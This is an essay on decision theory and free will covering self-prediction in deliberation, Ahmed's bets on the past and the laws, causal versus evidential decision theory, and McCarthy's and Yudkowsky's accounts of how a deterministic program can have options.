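Act credences can also affect the decision itself. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and will meet him there. The more he inclines towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting there, and the better Damascus looks. As he inclines back towards Damascus, the reverse happens. Hájek describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms models such deliberation. The agent starts with a credence for each option and uses these credences to calculate expected utilities. She then raises her credence in the options that do better than her present state of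 indecision, and repeats the process until her credences stop changing. Levi can therefore claim only that act credences have no use in ordinary choices, such as the one about the umbrella.

Hájek also has a good reply to Levi's worry that irrational acts would no longer be options. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. The delivery robot always turns in the direction to which its program assigns the highest value. Until the program has calculated the value of going right, that rule doesn't settle which way the robot will turn. Someone who saw at once which option was best would be certain of her choice, but, as Hájek says, she would have no need to deliberate.

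This reply also removes much of Gilboa's puzzle. The shopper can rule out the banana only by combining her self-knowledge with the result of comparing the fruits. Before she compares them, she knows that she will take the one she prefers, but not which one that is. If she remembers that she has always preferred apples, she can conclude immediately that she will take the apple, but then she doesn't need to compare them again. If she wants to check anyway, perhaps because the bananas look unusually good today, she is no longer taking her old preference for granted, so she can't use it to predict her choice.

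### Deciding as a way of knowing what one will do

The decision theorist James Joyce thinks deliberation requires an agent to have credences about her own acts. Liu and Price (2019) explain his model in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. In it, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on an act as it comes to look better than the alternatives, and she has made her decision when she is certain that she will decide on it.

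On most subjects this would be wishful thinking, since the agent comes to believe something because she likes it. Joyce replies that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions, an idea he takes from David Velleman's 1989 paper *Epistemic Freedom*. Suppose an agent knows she will do A if she believes she will, and B if she believes that instead. As soon as she adopts either belief, she will have good evidence for it. So her evidence beforehand doesn't settle which to adopt, and Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. He thinks people easily mistake it for freedom from causes. Someone whose act is already determined can still have epistemic freedom, because prior causes may determine which of the two beliefs she adopts.

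Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do, and that she must never reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." Liu and Price think that this brings him very close to the people he disagrees with. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that someone deciding whether to do something isn't trying to discover whether she will do it, because she can make that true or false. In Ramsey's terms, an intention grows stronger as she deliberates, and she forms a belief about her act only after she has formed the intention. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. Joyce and Ramsey both deny that she should settle the matter by looking at evidence about her habits.

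The difference between them may be more than a choice of words. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip in a student that controls her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts that she will go walking, but she hasn't decided to. A decision would also have given her a view of what she will do, but that view would have rested on her reasons for walking. Joyce could answer that her belief about the walk isn't self-fulfilling, since the chip will send her out whatever she believes. He still has to explain why a self-fulfilling belief would amount to a decision if she had no reasons for it.

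Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on *transparency* to try to explain why evidence about oneself plays no part in deliberation. (The title comes from "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", Hájek's name for the thesis he attacks.) If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind. Questions about what you are about to do are similar. When the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, you think about toast. When she asks whether you expect to order toast tomorrow, you may think about your habits. If she asks whether you will have toast this morning and also whether you expect to order it this morning, the extra question is odd, because you would answer it by making the decision she has already asked for.

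Hájek objects that the agent should know more about her own acts than onlookers do, since she can notice inclinations they cannot see. He adds that it would be strange for her credence about what she will do to vanish when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops, without her having learned anything. Liu and Price answer with the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident that the butler was guilty until she found new evidence at lunch. While she works out what the evidence means, it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident, and no other figure is available yet. Real reasoners take time to revise their beliefs, so such gaps are normal.

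The detective example shows that such gaps are harmless, but not that an agent must have them. Liu and Price concede that she could carry a phone with an assistant that goes on estimating what she will do. They reply that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for her decision, and they admit that their thesis fails on a looser use of the word "agent". Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call an agent and what to call a credence. Someone designing a program can avoid most of it by having one part of the program store a forecast of its output while another part compares the options. The forecast can also help the program decide which options to examine first. In ordinary cases, the designer only has to make sure that the program doesn't value an option more highly just because it is likely to choose that option.

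### Difficult resolutions

This separation is harder to maintain when an agent has good reason to doubt she will carry out her decision. *Deliberation and prediction*, by the philosopher Katia Vavova, uses an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, which requires months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

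Vavova compares a runner who has a poor record of keeping her resolution to train with one who trains reliably but needs to win a place in the race by lottery, with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the runner with the poor record would be wrong to treat her chance of keeping her resolution as a lottery, because whether she goes on training is up to her. She would also be wrong to ignore her record, just as a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may choose a method that is bound to fail. Vavova therefore takes a middle position, on which deliberation complicates prediction without excluding it. Predictions about oneself remain relevant, but in a different way than they would be to an onlooker.

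She hasn't worked out the formal details. She suggests that the runner may be more confident of success than the statistics alone would justify. She also suggests that the statistics are weaker evidence when the outcome is up to the runner. On either suggestion the runner keeps an act credence, so Hájek's complaints about gaps don't apply. But neither explains how much more confident the runner may be, and a runner who has failed seven times out of ten could easily use them as an excuse for optimism.

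The marathon is also not a clear counterexample to Spohn and Levi, since the runner can't choose today to finish the race. Today she can sign up, join a running club, or do neither. Whether she trains on a wet morning in February is a later choice, and Spohn and Levi allow her to predict later choices. She can use the 30 per cent figure to estimate the likely results of signing up, and she may find that joining the club raises the figure enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Vavova's puzzle about how she can sincerely resolve to finish remains, but it concerns commitment over time.

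This way of modelling the runner could excuse her too easily. If she expects to skip training, she might conclude that she has no reason to do what a more determined person would do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the objections to self-prediction don't justify banning it completely, but that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still carries some independent weight, even for people who will fall short.

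### The door that may be locked

An agent can deliberate, then, with or without a credence about what she will do. This leaves open whether she must believe that she has free will. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that by deliberating, a person shows that she believes each of her options is possible for her. He also thinks that determinism would leave her only one possible act, so on his view a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

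Van Inwagen supports this with the case of someone in a room with two doors who believes that one of them is locked but has no idea which. He says that she cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, only about which door to try.

The case is a problem for the view that deliberation requires only *epistemic openness*. An option is epistemically open to an agent if nothing she knows rules it out. Leaving by the left door and leaving by the right are both open to her in this sense. If epistemic openness were enough, she could decide to leave by the left door as easily as someone who knew that both doors were unlocked.

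But the case doesn't show that she needs to believe in free will. In the 1980s, Tomis Kapitan proposed that a deliberator needs to presume two things about each option: that what she takes for granted leaves it open whether she will do it, and that she would do it if she chose to. The woman in the room lacks the second presumption because she believes that one of the doors would not let her out even if she chose it. A determinist can have both. She can think that causes she doesn't know about have already settled which door she will choose, and also that she will get through an unlocked door if she chooses it.

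Derk Pereboom defends similar conditions. He denies that people have the kind of free will that blame would require, but he thinks that he can still deliberate without contradicting himself. He also allows for agents who haven't noticed everything that follows from their beliefs, so an option can stay open for someone whose beliefs rule it out, as long as she hasn't realised that they do. According to Dana Nelkin, a deliberator has to think that her deliberation will explain why she does one thing rather than another. Nelkin too thinks that this belief is compatible with believing in determinism.

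Now suppose that there is only one door, which the woman thinks may be locked, and that she could climb out of a window instead. She believes neither that she can leave by the door nor that she can't. The modeller can easily represent this in Savage's model by describing the option as *trying* the door and treating the lock as an uncertain state of the world. Say that getting out by the door is worth 10, finding it locked is worth 0, and climbing out of the window is worth 5. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely that the door is unlocked, trying it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than the 5 for the window, so she should try it. She needs to believe that her hand will turn the handle if she decides to turn it, but not that the door will open. If she doubted even that her hand would turn the handle, perhaps because her wrist is injured, the modeller could treat the state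 of her wrist as uncertain too.

A person can also deliberate rationally about leaving by a door that she wrongly believes is unlocked. Whether she can deliberate about leaving depends on what she believes about the door, not on whether it is locked.

These cases favour Kapitan's and Pereboom's account for a model that is neutral about free will. List requires the options to be real possibilities, and van Inwagen requires the agent to believe that they are. Gilboa's account isn't neutral either, because calling the agent's sense of freedom an illusion implies that she isn't free. Spohn's diagrams are neutral, but his claim that our acts are truly first causes isn't. Velleman and Joyce are neutral about determinism, but they require the agent to have beliefs about her own decisions, which a simple program may not have. Nelkin's condition is neutral too, but it requires an agent who can think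 about her own deliberation.

On Kapitan's and Pereboom's account, the modeller need only assume that nothing the agent has worked out so far rules out an option, and that the agent expects the act to follow if she chooses it. The shopper comparing fruit meets both conditions without any illusion. She hasn't yet ruled out the banana, and she correctly expects to get it if she chooses it. Once she concludes that she will take the apple, the banana is no longer open in this sense, but by then she has finished comparing.

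## Choosing while believing that the act may already be determined

A determinist can compare an apple with a banana without contradicting herself, since the unknown causes of her choice make no difference to how good the fruit is. Her belief in determinism matters when those causes also affect how good her options are. She then needs to know what else would have been different if she had chosen the other option, and causal and evidential decision theorists give her opposite advice.

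### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed a case of this kind to refute causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | gain $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | gain $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2, and Suzie understands it that way. She believes in determinism and also thinks she is free to take either bet.

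A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing Suzie does now can affect the past, so she should use the same probability p for P whichever bet she is considering. Bet 1 is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars, so Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is.

But Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1 instead of winning $10. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to, so P is true and she wins $1. An evidential decision theorist therefore values the bets at −$1 and $1, and recommends Bet 2. Ahmed thinks this is obviously right, and points out that a bookmaker could keep taking dollars from anyone who kept choosing Bet 1.

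The wording of P needs care. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on the determinism chapter of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that P as stated implies that Suzie will take Bet 2. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, and a causal decision theorist can agree with Ahmed. In Ahmed's more exact version, P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that Suzie will lower her hand, which is the signal for Bet 2. According to the post, even this version is ambiguous, and it would be better to spell out the ancient state directly.

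How Billy settles the bet also matters. If he watches Suzie's hand, her payoff depends on what she does now, and both theories recommend Bet 2. The case tests causal decision theory only if the payoff depends on the ancient state itself. The post compares that version to Newcomb's problem, with P as the forecast, and leans towards the option corresponding to Bet 1.

Ahmed expected this comparison. He reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, whereas many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, some of the people he asked may have been imagining that Billy would watch Suzie's hand. Ahmed's stronger reply is that hardly anyone believes in an infallible predictor, but many sensible people believe that they are both free and determined, and a decision theory ought to give them good advice.

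### A bet on the laws

In the companion case, from Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She is writing the conclusion to a paper and must either endorse L or deny it. She cares only about getting it right, so she should clearly endorse L.

Many causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent did it, and they often use David Lewis's account of what "would" means. To work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, we imagine a world that matches ours until just before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as one extra neuron firing in violation of our world's laws of nature, and afterwards events follow those laws again.

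Suppose that L is true and the scientist endorses it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same but her act different, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose that L is true and she denies it. She is wrong, but if she had endorsed L, it would have been false and she would still have been wrong. Whenever endorsing L would be correct, denying it would be correct too. Denying L therefore seems at least as good as endorsing it, however strong the evidence for L. *Decision-making under determinism* imagines someone who followed this advice defending herself to a colleague by saying that she believes L, but that it would have been false if she had endorsed it.

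Ahmed argues that Suzie's bet has the same structure. On Lewis's account, in the nearby worlds where she wins $10 on Bet 1, a miracle makes her take it. By taking Bet 1, she is therefore betting one dollar, at ten to one, that a law of nature is about to fail.

Both cases depend on the same difficulty. Causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, which includes the past and the laws. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together determine what she does, so we can't vary her act while holding both fixed. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara traces the counterexamples to this feature of the standard theory of counterfactuals. Which of the two we vary matters to someone betting on the past or the laws, but not to someone deciding about an umbrella, because the chance of rain is the same either way.

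### What would have been different

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses one set of payoffs to show that varying either the laws or the past causes trouble:

| | The condition holds | The condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

The condition in his miracle bet is that no miracle ever happens, and the condition in his past bet is that the universe began in a particular state, c. In each case the agent is certain that the condition holds, so she should take bet a.

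If the laws would have been different had she chosen differently, b looks better in the miracle bet whichever option she takes. If she takes a, she gets $10 but thinks b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If she takes b, she gets $1 and thinks a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. If the past would have been different instead, the same reasoning favours b in the past bet.

Some philosophers accept that the past depends on our acts in this way. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Cian Dorr makes a strong case for this view, which yields Ahmed's preferred answers that Suzie should take Bet 2 and the scientist should endorse L. Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that under determinism either the laws or the past would have been different if we had acted differently, although our acts cause neither. He concludes that we should choose by what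 would happen if we performed each act, even where this differs from what the act would cause. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, disputes the contrast between the two theories, because the earliest versions of causal decision theory used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* raises a more serious objection, that Suzie's taking Bet 2 doesn't bring about a welcome past, so it is unclear why such a past should count in favour of taking the bet.

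Gallow prefers to keep both the past and the laws fixed. In his view, if the agent had chosen b, there would have been no miracle and the universe would still have begun in c. No possible world fits that description, so he has to reject the rule, accepted by most logicians, that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. Williamson and Sandgren get a similar result by allowing *impossible worlds*, which contain a contradiction. The nearest world in which the agent acts differently then has the same past, the same laws and one small impossibility at the moment of her act. This fits the ordinary way of talking, in which dropping a cup might break it but wouldn't make Newtonian physics false. On either view, the scientist should endorse L whenever she thinks it more likely to be true than false.

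Neither repair helps with Suzie's bet. P concerns only the ancient state and the actual laws, so P stays fixed if they do, and Bet 1 is still $9 better. Gallow's past bet is easier because his agent already knows what the past was like.

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose a further rule for such cases: an agent should give no weight to an outcome that she knows could happen only if a law were broken. Their main example is Simone, who is 99 per cent sure of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 when H is true and loses $10 when H is false. The bet seems to be worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet, so if she bets and no law is broken, she can only lose. Under the new rule, she therefore ignores the car and refuses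 the bet.

Suzie likewise ignores the $10 gain and the $10 loss, which leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. The rule doesn't affect ordinary choices, because a determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella knows that some outcomes would break a law but not which ones. But for Suzie it amounts to evidential reasoning, since she counts only the payoff that each bet is certain to bring.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws* reports James Joyce's reply that the bet on the laws may not be a genuine decision problem, although he ends up defending the odd advice to deny the laws. One might say the same about Suzie's bet, because two of the four outcomes in her table cannot happen. Ahmed answers that causal decision theorists must give all four some weight, since they use the same probability of P for both bets. Suzie also meets Kapitan's and Pereboom's conditions for ordinary deliberation, because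 nothing she has worked out so far rules out either bet and she expects to make the one she picks. If causal decision theory doesn't apply to her, it gives no advice to someone who seems to be making a choice.

Nor would it be enough to give up determinism. Ahmed describes chancy laws on which some proposition Q about the past is 20 per cent likely if Suzie takes the first of two new bets and 80 per cent likely if she takes the second:

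| | Q is true | Q is false | Expected value given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | gain $3 | lose $1 | −$0.20 |
| Second bet | gain $1 | lose $3 | $0.20 |

The first bet is better whether or not Q is true, so a causal decision theorist recommends it, although people who take it lose money on average.

Ahmed thinks these cases favour evidential decision theory, but *Decision-making under determinism* describes one that is a problem for evidentialists too. An agent has strong evidence for the laws L and for a description of the past, which together entail that she will lower her arm. Lowering it signals that she accepts both, and raising it signals that she doesn't. She believes both, so it seems that she should lower it. But her signal is only very likely to be correct if she lowers her arm, whereas it is certain to be correct if she raises it, because then the laws and the description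 cannot both be true. An evidential decision theorist must therefore recommend raising it if the agent wants her signal to be correct. Ahmed could accept this, because everyone who raises an arm is right, just as everyone who takes Bet 2 wins. He would then have to give up the principle that people should affirm what their evidence supports, which is much of what makes the scientist's case persuasive.

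### Whether causal decision theory requires disbelief in determinism

Another argument goes further and concludes that anyone who follows causal decision theory must disbelieve determinism. It uses an imaginary adviser who wants the best for the agent and knows everything except what she will choose and what her choice will cause. The agent should try to make the choice that this adviser would be most pleased to hear about. If K is everything the adviser knows, the value of an act A is the expected value of the world given both A and K. Under determinism, K rules out every act but one. An expectation given something impossible is undefined, so an agent who believes determinism must also believe that some of the values she is trying to compare don't exist.

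This assumes that the adviser must use conditional expectations. In Savage's model, an act can have an outcome even in a state where the agent will not do it. Suppose an engineer has a complete record of the delivery robot's memory and knows that it will go right. She can still work out that going left is worth 6 by asking where the motor would take the robot if the output register held "left". She uses everything she knows about the corridor and the motor, but not what she knows about how the register gets its contents.

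The argument shows that a causal decision theorist cannot hold fixed everything that happened before the act. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that if we put back what the engineer left out, we get a contradictory outcome, and it is unclear how to value it. We can usually leave out the causes of an act because nobody cares about them, but Suzie can't ignore them so easily because they determine what she is paid.

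### The act as an intervention

Causal modellers have a standard method for leaving out an act's causes. They write an equation for each variable that has causes in the model, giving its value in terms of those causes. To suppose that the agent acts differently, they delete the equation for her act, set the act to the new value and recalculate its effects. This procedure, called an *intervention*, removes the arrows into the act in a diagram of the model, which leaves the act exogenous in Spohn's sense.

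The cut makes a large difference in a standard problem about smoking. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which a lesion makes people love smoking and causes lung cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. One per cent of people without the lesion get lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90 per cent of people with it smoke, as do 10 per cent of people without it.

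| | Chance of cancer, arrow kept | Expected value | Chance of cancer, arrow cut | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 89.2% | $109,000 | 50% | $501,000 |
| Don't smoke | 10.8% | $892,000 | 50% | $500,000 |

If we keep the causal arrow from the lesion to smoking, smoking is evidence of the lesion and looks like a very bad choice. Cutting the arrow makes the agent's chance of having the lesion the same whether or not it smokes, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

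Cutting the arrow could mean that her choice really has no causes, or it could just be a way to calculate. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) interprets the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock as taking the first view, as an evidentialist who thinks that free choices come from an uncaused will. Gallow uses the cut only to work out what would happen if the agent chose differently.

These views differ about what she should believe after she has smoked. If her choice had no causes, it is no evidence about the lesion, and she should still think she has a 50 per cent chance of cancer. If the cut was only a way of calculating, she should now put the chance at 89.2 per cent. Gallow thinks that Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, in their 1994 paper, confuse the probabilities used to evaluate an act with the agent's actual beliefs. This confusion makes it seem that, for a causal decision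 theorist, an agent's choice can never be evidence of what someone predicted.

The difference also matters when an agent has information from the future. Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have both proposed changes to causal decision theory for such cases. In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left a toy for you or for your sister, and a reliable oracle says that the toy is in whichever gift you will put a sticker on. If the toy is worth 100 to you, then under Hitchcock's method putting the sticker on your own gift has a value of 100 and putting it on your sister's has a value of 0. Hitchcock makes the cut before taking the oracle's information into account, while Gallow makes it afterwards and values both acts equally, because a sticker can't change what Santa packed.

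We can use the cut as a calculating device without assuming that anyone is free. The engineer who sets the robot's register to "left" in her calculation doesn't believe that the register fills itself. But the resulting advice can still be unsatisfactory. If we cut the arrow from the past to Suzie's hand, Bet 1 comes out as the better bet. She takes it, updates her beliefs on having taken it, and is then certain that she has lost a dollar.

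### Deciding as finding out

*Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that we don't change anything by deciding. It compares an agent to a passenger turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. On this view, when we seem to make a decision, we are learning which possible world is actual. To solve a decision problem, we list the worlds that fit its description and compare how good they are.

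With a perfect predictor, for instance, there is no world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million. If two people reason identically, there are only two worlds, one in which both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each and one in which both defect and get $1,000 each. Suzie's problem also has two worlds, worth −$1 and $1.

Listing worlds is a good way to find outcomes that cannot happen, but the steering wheel is a poor comparison. A commenter objects that real steering wheels do steer cars, and that people ask what a driverless car saw and decided before a crash. Someone replies that physics contains no "top-down causation" of this kind. The robot doesn't need top-down causation. It goes right because its program has calculated the value of going right, and it would have gone left if that value had been 0.

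When the robot decides, it learns how much going right is worth. But an agent can't work out what to do from a list of worlds. According to the post, the two identical reasoners would probably be smart enough to cooperate, and in a real case we would wait and see. An observer can wait, but if the reasoners only wait to see what they will do, neither has decided anything.

### A wager for assuming free will

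Another response to uncertainty about free will is a wager. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has free will. Being right about it is worth 1 to her, and being wrong is worth 0. Believing in free will then has an expected value of 0.1, and disbelieving in it 0.9. According to the wager, she should ignore the possibility that she has no free will, because what she believes would then already be settled. Counting only the possibility that she has free will, believing is worth 0.1 and disbelieving 0, so she should assume that she has it unless she is certain that she doesn't.

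The objection is that these numbers are no longer expected values, because they leave out nine-tenths of the probability. The omitted amounts would cancel only if both beliefs were worth the same to her in a world without free will. They are 0.9 for disbelief, which would be correct in such a world, and 0 for belief, which would be wrong. The wager makes the same mistake as fatalism, which is to assume that a choice makes no difference if it is already settled.

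The mistake could cost her money. Suppose she thinks determinism is 90 per cent likely and would rule out free will. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $1 and pays $2 if determinism is true, so her expected gain from buying it is 0.9 × $2 − $1 = $0.80. If she ignores every deterministic world, the ticket looks like a certain loss and she refuses it. She would refuse it even if she were 99 per cent sure of determinism, much as the scientist may deny L however good her evidence for it.

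## How a deterministic program can have options

An engineer can work out where the delivery robot would go if its output register held "left". The robot's program does a similar calculation before the robot turns. It estimates what each of the three acts on its menu would be worth and writes the best one to the register. It was always going to write "right", but it does so by comparing the value of going right with the value of going left.

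On the computational account, a program has options when its search represents acts as reachable and evaluates them before the program outputs one. The search can be entirely deterministic. Several people have proposed versions of this account, and the most exact comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

### A branching theory inside a deterministic mechanism

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One part computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action with the preferred consequences and carries it out. He describes both in the *situation calculus*, a logical language for reasoning about how events change the world.

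The basic function in this language is Result(e, s), the situation that event e would produce in situation s. A theory of Result covers many events for each situation but doesn't specify which one happens, so it describes a tree of possible futures. McCarthy calls such a theory non-deterministic. To describe what actually happens, he adds the statement Occurs(e, s), which means that e happens in s and that Result(e, s) is the next situation.

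An agent with two possible actions, a₁ and a₂, then needs only two formulas:

Occurs(Does(agent, Choose(agent, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(agent, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

According to the first formula, the agent does whatever Choose returns. The other formula defines Choose as a comparison between two results. McCarthy applies them to a man called greedy John, who is in situation S0:

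1. Action A1 would lead to situation S1, in which John has $2 million.
2. Action A2 would lead to situation S2, in which John has $1 million.
3. John prefers any situation in which he is richer.

It follows that John prefers S1 to S2, so Choose returns A1, and John does A1. The first two statements alone describe two futures, and adding the rest leaves only one. But the derivation depends on the statement about S2, even though S2 never occurs. In McCarthy's terms, a deterministic process uses a non-deterministic theory as a computational device.

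S1 and S2 specify how rich John would be but leave out the weather and his neurons, so they are not complete possible worlds. This lets John consider A2 without contradicting anything he knows about physics. For List, more than one future must be really possible at his coarser level, whereas McCarthy only needs the mechanism to use a coarse description while it computes.

McCarthy calls the result free will, or "imitation free will" for people whose philosophy doesn't allow them to call it free will. He leaves out praise and blame, and he doesn't require the agent to know that it has choices. The formulas don't depend on the name, so someone who thinks free will requires indeterminism can accept the whole derivation and say that John compares two predicted results and does whatever leads to the one he prefers.

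### What one part of a machine can do

The formulas assume that A1 and A2 are both things John can do. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) defines "can" for the parts of a deterministic machine, revising an account he and Patrick Hayes published in 1969. He treats the world as a system of automata. Each has a state, receives signals from others, and moves to a new state at each clock tick according to a fixed rule.

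To find out what one component can bring about, we disconnect its outgoing signal lines and imagine sending our own signals along them. The component can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make the condition true, even if the component would never send that sequence.

McCarthy's example has three components, which all start in state 0:

- Component 1 sends the signal 2 while its state is 0 and the signal 1 after that. Its state rises by 1 at every tick.
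- Component 2 adds to its own state the signal from component 1 and twice the signal from component 3.
- Component 3 sends 0 while its state is 0, and its state never changes from 0.

Now take the condition that component 2 is in state 1:

| | Signal from component 1 at time 0 | Signal from component 3 at time 0 | State of component 2 at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disconnected | 2 | 0 | 2 |
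| We replace component 1's signal with 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| We replace component 3's signal with 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Component 2 goes from state 0 to state 2 and its state never falls, so it will never be in state 1. Component 1 could put it in state 1 by sending a 1 at the start, but won't. Component 3 can't, because component 1's signal already takes component 2 to state 2, and no signal in the example is negative. McCarthy sums up component 1's position as "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

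Disconnecting a component's output is much like cutting the arrows into an act in a causal model. So what a component can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. Any other component connected to the same output line could do the same things.

This sounds wrong for people, because we think what a person can do depends partly on the person. McCarthy answers this by making the cut in different places. If we cut at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry her over it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, she can't jump over a building, but she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep her upright. We could also imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. If we cut there, she can't dial the president's private number,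 because she doesn't know it.

McCarthy thinks all these senses of "can" are useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one. However, none of the three cuts gives the right answer about Luke, whose agoraphobia stops him from deciding to go outside. Even if we cut at the organ of will, we supply the decision Luke is unable to make, so he counts as able to go. The definition therefore has the same weakness as the classical compatibilist test.

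When a component receives signals from outside the system, the definition has a strict version and a weaker one. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random and a machine has to press the button of the same colour. In the strict sense the machine can't do it, because no fixed sequence of presses is sure to succeed. In the weaker sense it can, because some machine in its place could watch the lamp and press the matching button. The weaker sense is closer to what we usually mean by "can", since we expect people to respond to what they see.

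What a component can do also depends on how we divide the world into components. McCarthy imagines a Martian who looks at a room full of people and treats all the heads as one component and all the bodies as another. He replies that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads. He also sketches a counting argument that very few systems can be divided into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system with one such division is very unlikely to have another. If he is right, our ordinary division of the world into people and things isn't arbitrary, and neither are the abilities it implies.

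### Reachable states in a search

McCarthy's automata show what a component can do, whether or not anything in it represents that fact. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky 2008) explains "could" by how a planning program finds a route to its goal. The program labels its present state as reachable, then labels every state that some action would lead to from a reachable state, and continues until the goal has the label too. Someone in San Jose who knows how to drive to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley as reachable without making the trip.

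The program has to label its basic actions as reachable before it starts searching, since otherwise it would have nothing to search. If it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then it labels breaking the window as reachable too. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains plan in a similar way, and that the feeling of being able to do something is how this label feels to the person planning. He thinks the labels are compatible with determinism because they are part of the plan, not of physics. The two seem to conflict because people take determinism to mean that every action but one is impossible.

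On this account, someone standing a step from a cliff edge can truthfully say that she could jump off if she wanted to, even though it is physically impossible that she will, because her brain will never choose to. Yudkowsky warns against confusing this "could" with the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means that there is some chance of a heart attack. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would describe a strange ability.

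Yudkowsky describes the feeling of freedom more fully in *The Ultimate Source* (2008). It occurs when he believes he can carry out each of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which he will take, and is still judging their consequences. This is close to the two conditions Kapitan proposed for deliberation. Yudkowsky is willing to call the feeling free will, but he usually avoids the phrase because people mean too many different things by it. So he and McCarthy describe much the same mechanism, and disagree mainly about whether the name is helpful.

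The label can also be wrong. Suppose the motor for the robot's left turn has burned out and the program hasn't been updated. Its search still treats "left" as a basic action and works out what turning left would be worth. By McCarthy's test, the program can't make the robot go left, because no signal in the register would do it. The traveller who plans to catch a cancelled train is in the same position. A modeller who lists an agent's options should therefore say whether they are the actions its search considers or the ones its output could bring about.

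### Why a program would consider acts it will not take

Writers on AI design sometimes use the term *could/should agent* for a program that has a list of acts labelled as ones it could take, assigns each act the payoff it would get by taking it, and outputs the act with the highest payoff. This raises the question of why anyone would build such a program, since it is as deterministic as any other machine and spends time on acts it will never perform.

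The definition is also easy to satisfy with a useless program. An engineer could give the robot a list of acts with a random number for each. The robot would pick the act with the highest number, as the definition requires, and would often go the wrong way. The comparison helps only if the numbers reflect what would happen if the program output each act. In McCarthy's terms, the program's theory of Result has to agree roughly with what we would find by disconnecting its output and feeding in each signal ourselves.

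A distinction that McCarthy attributes to the computer scientist Gary Drescher helps explain the benefit. *Situation-action* laws go directly from a situation to an act, whereas a system using the *prediction-value* approach predicts what its acts would lead to and evaluates the predicted results. The *choice machines* in Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* use the prediction-value approach. McCarthy thinks they match his own model fairly well, although Drescher places them in a more elaborate theory.

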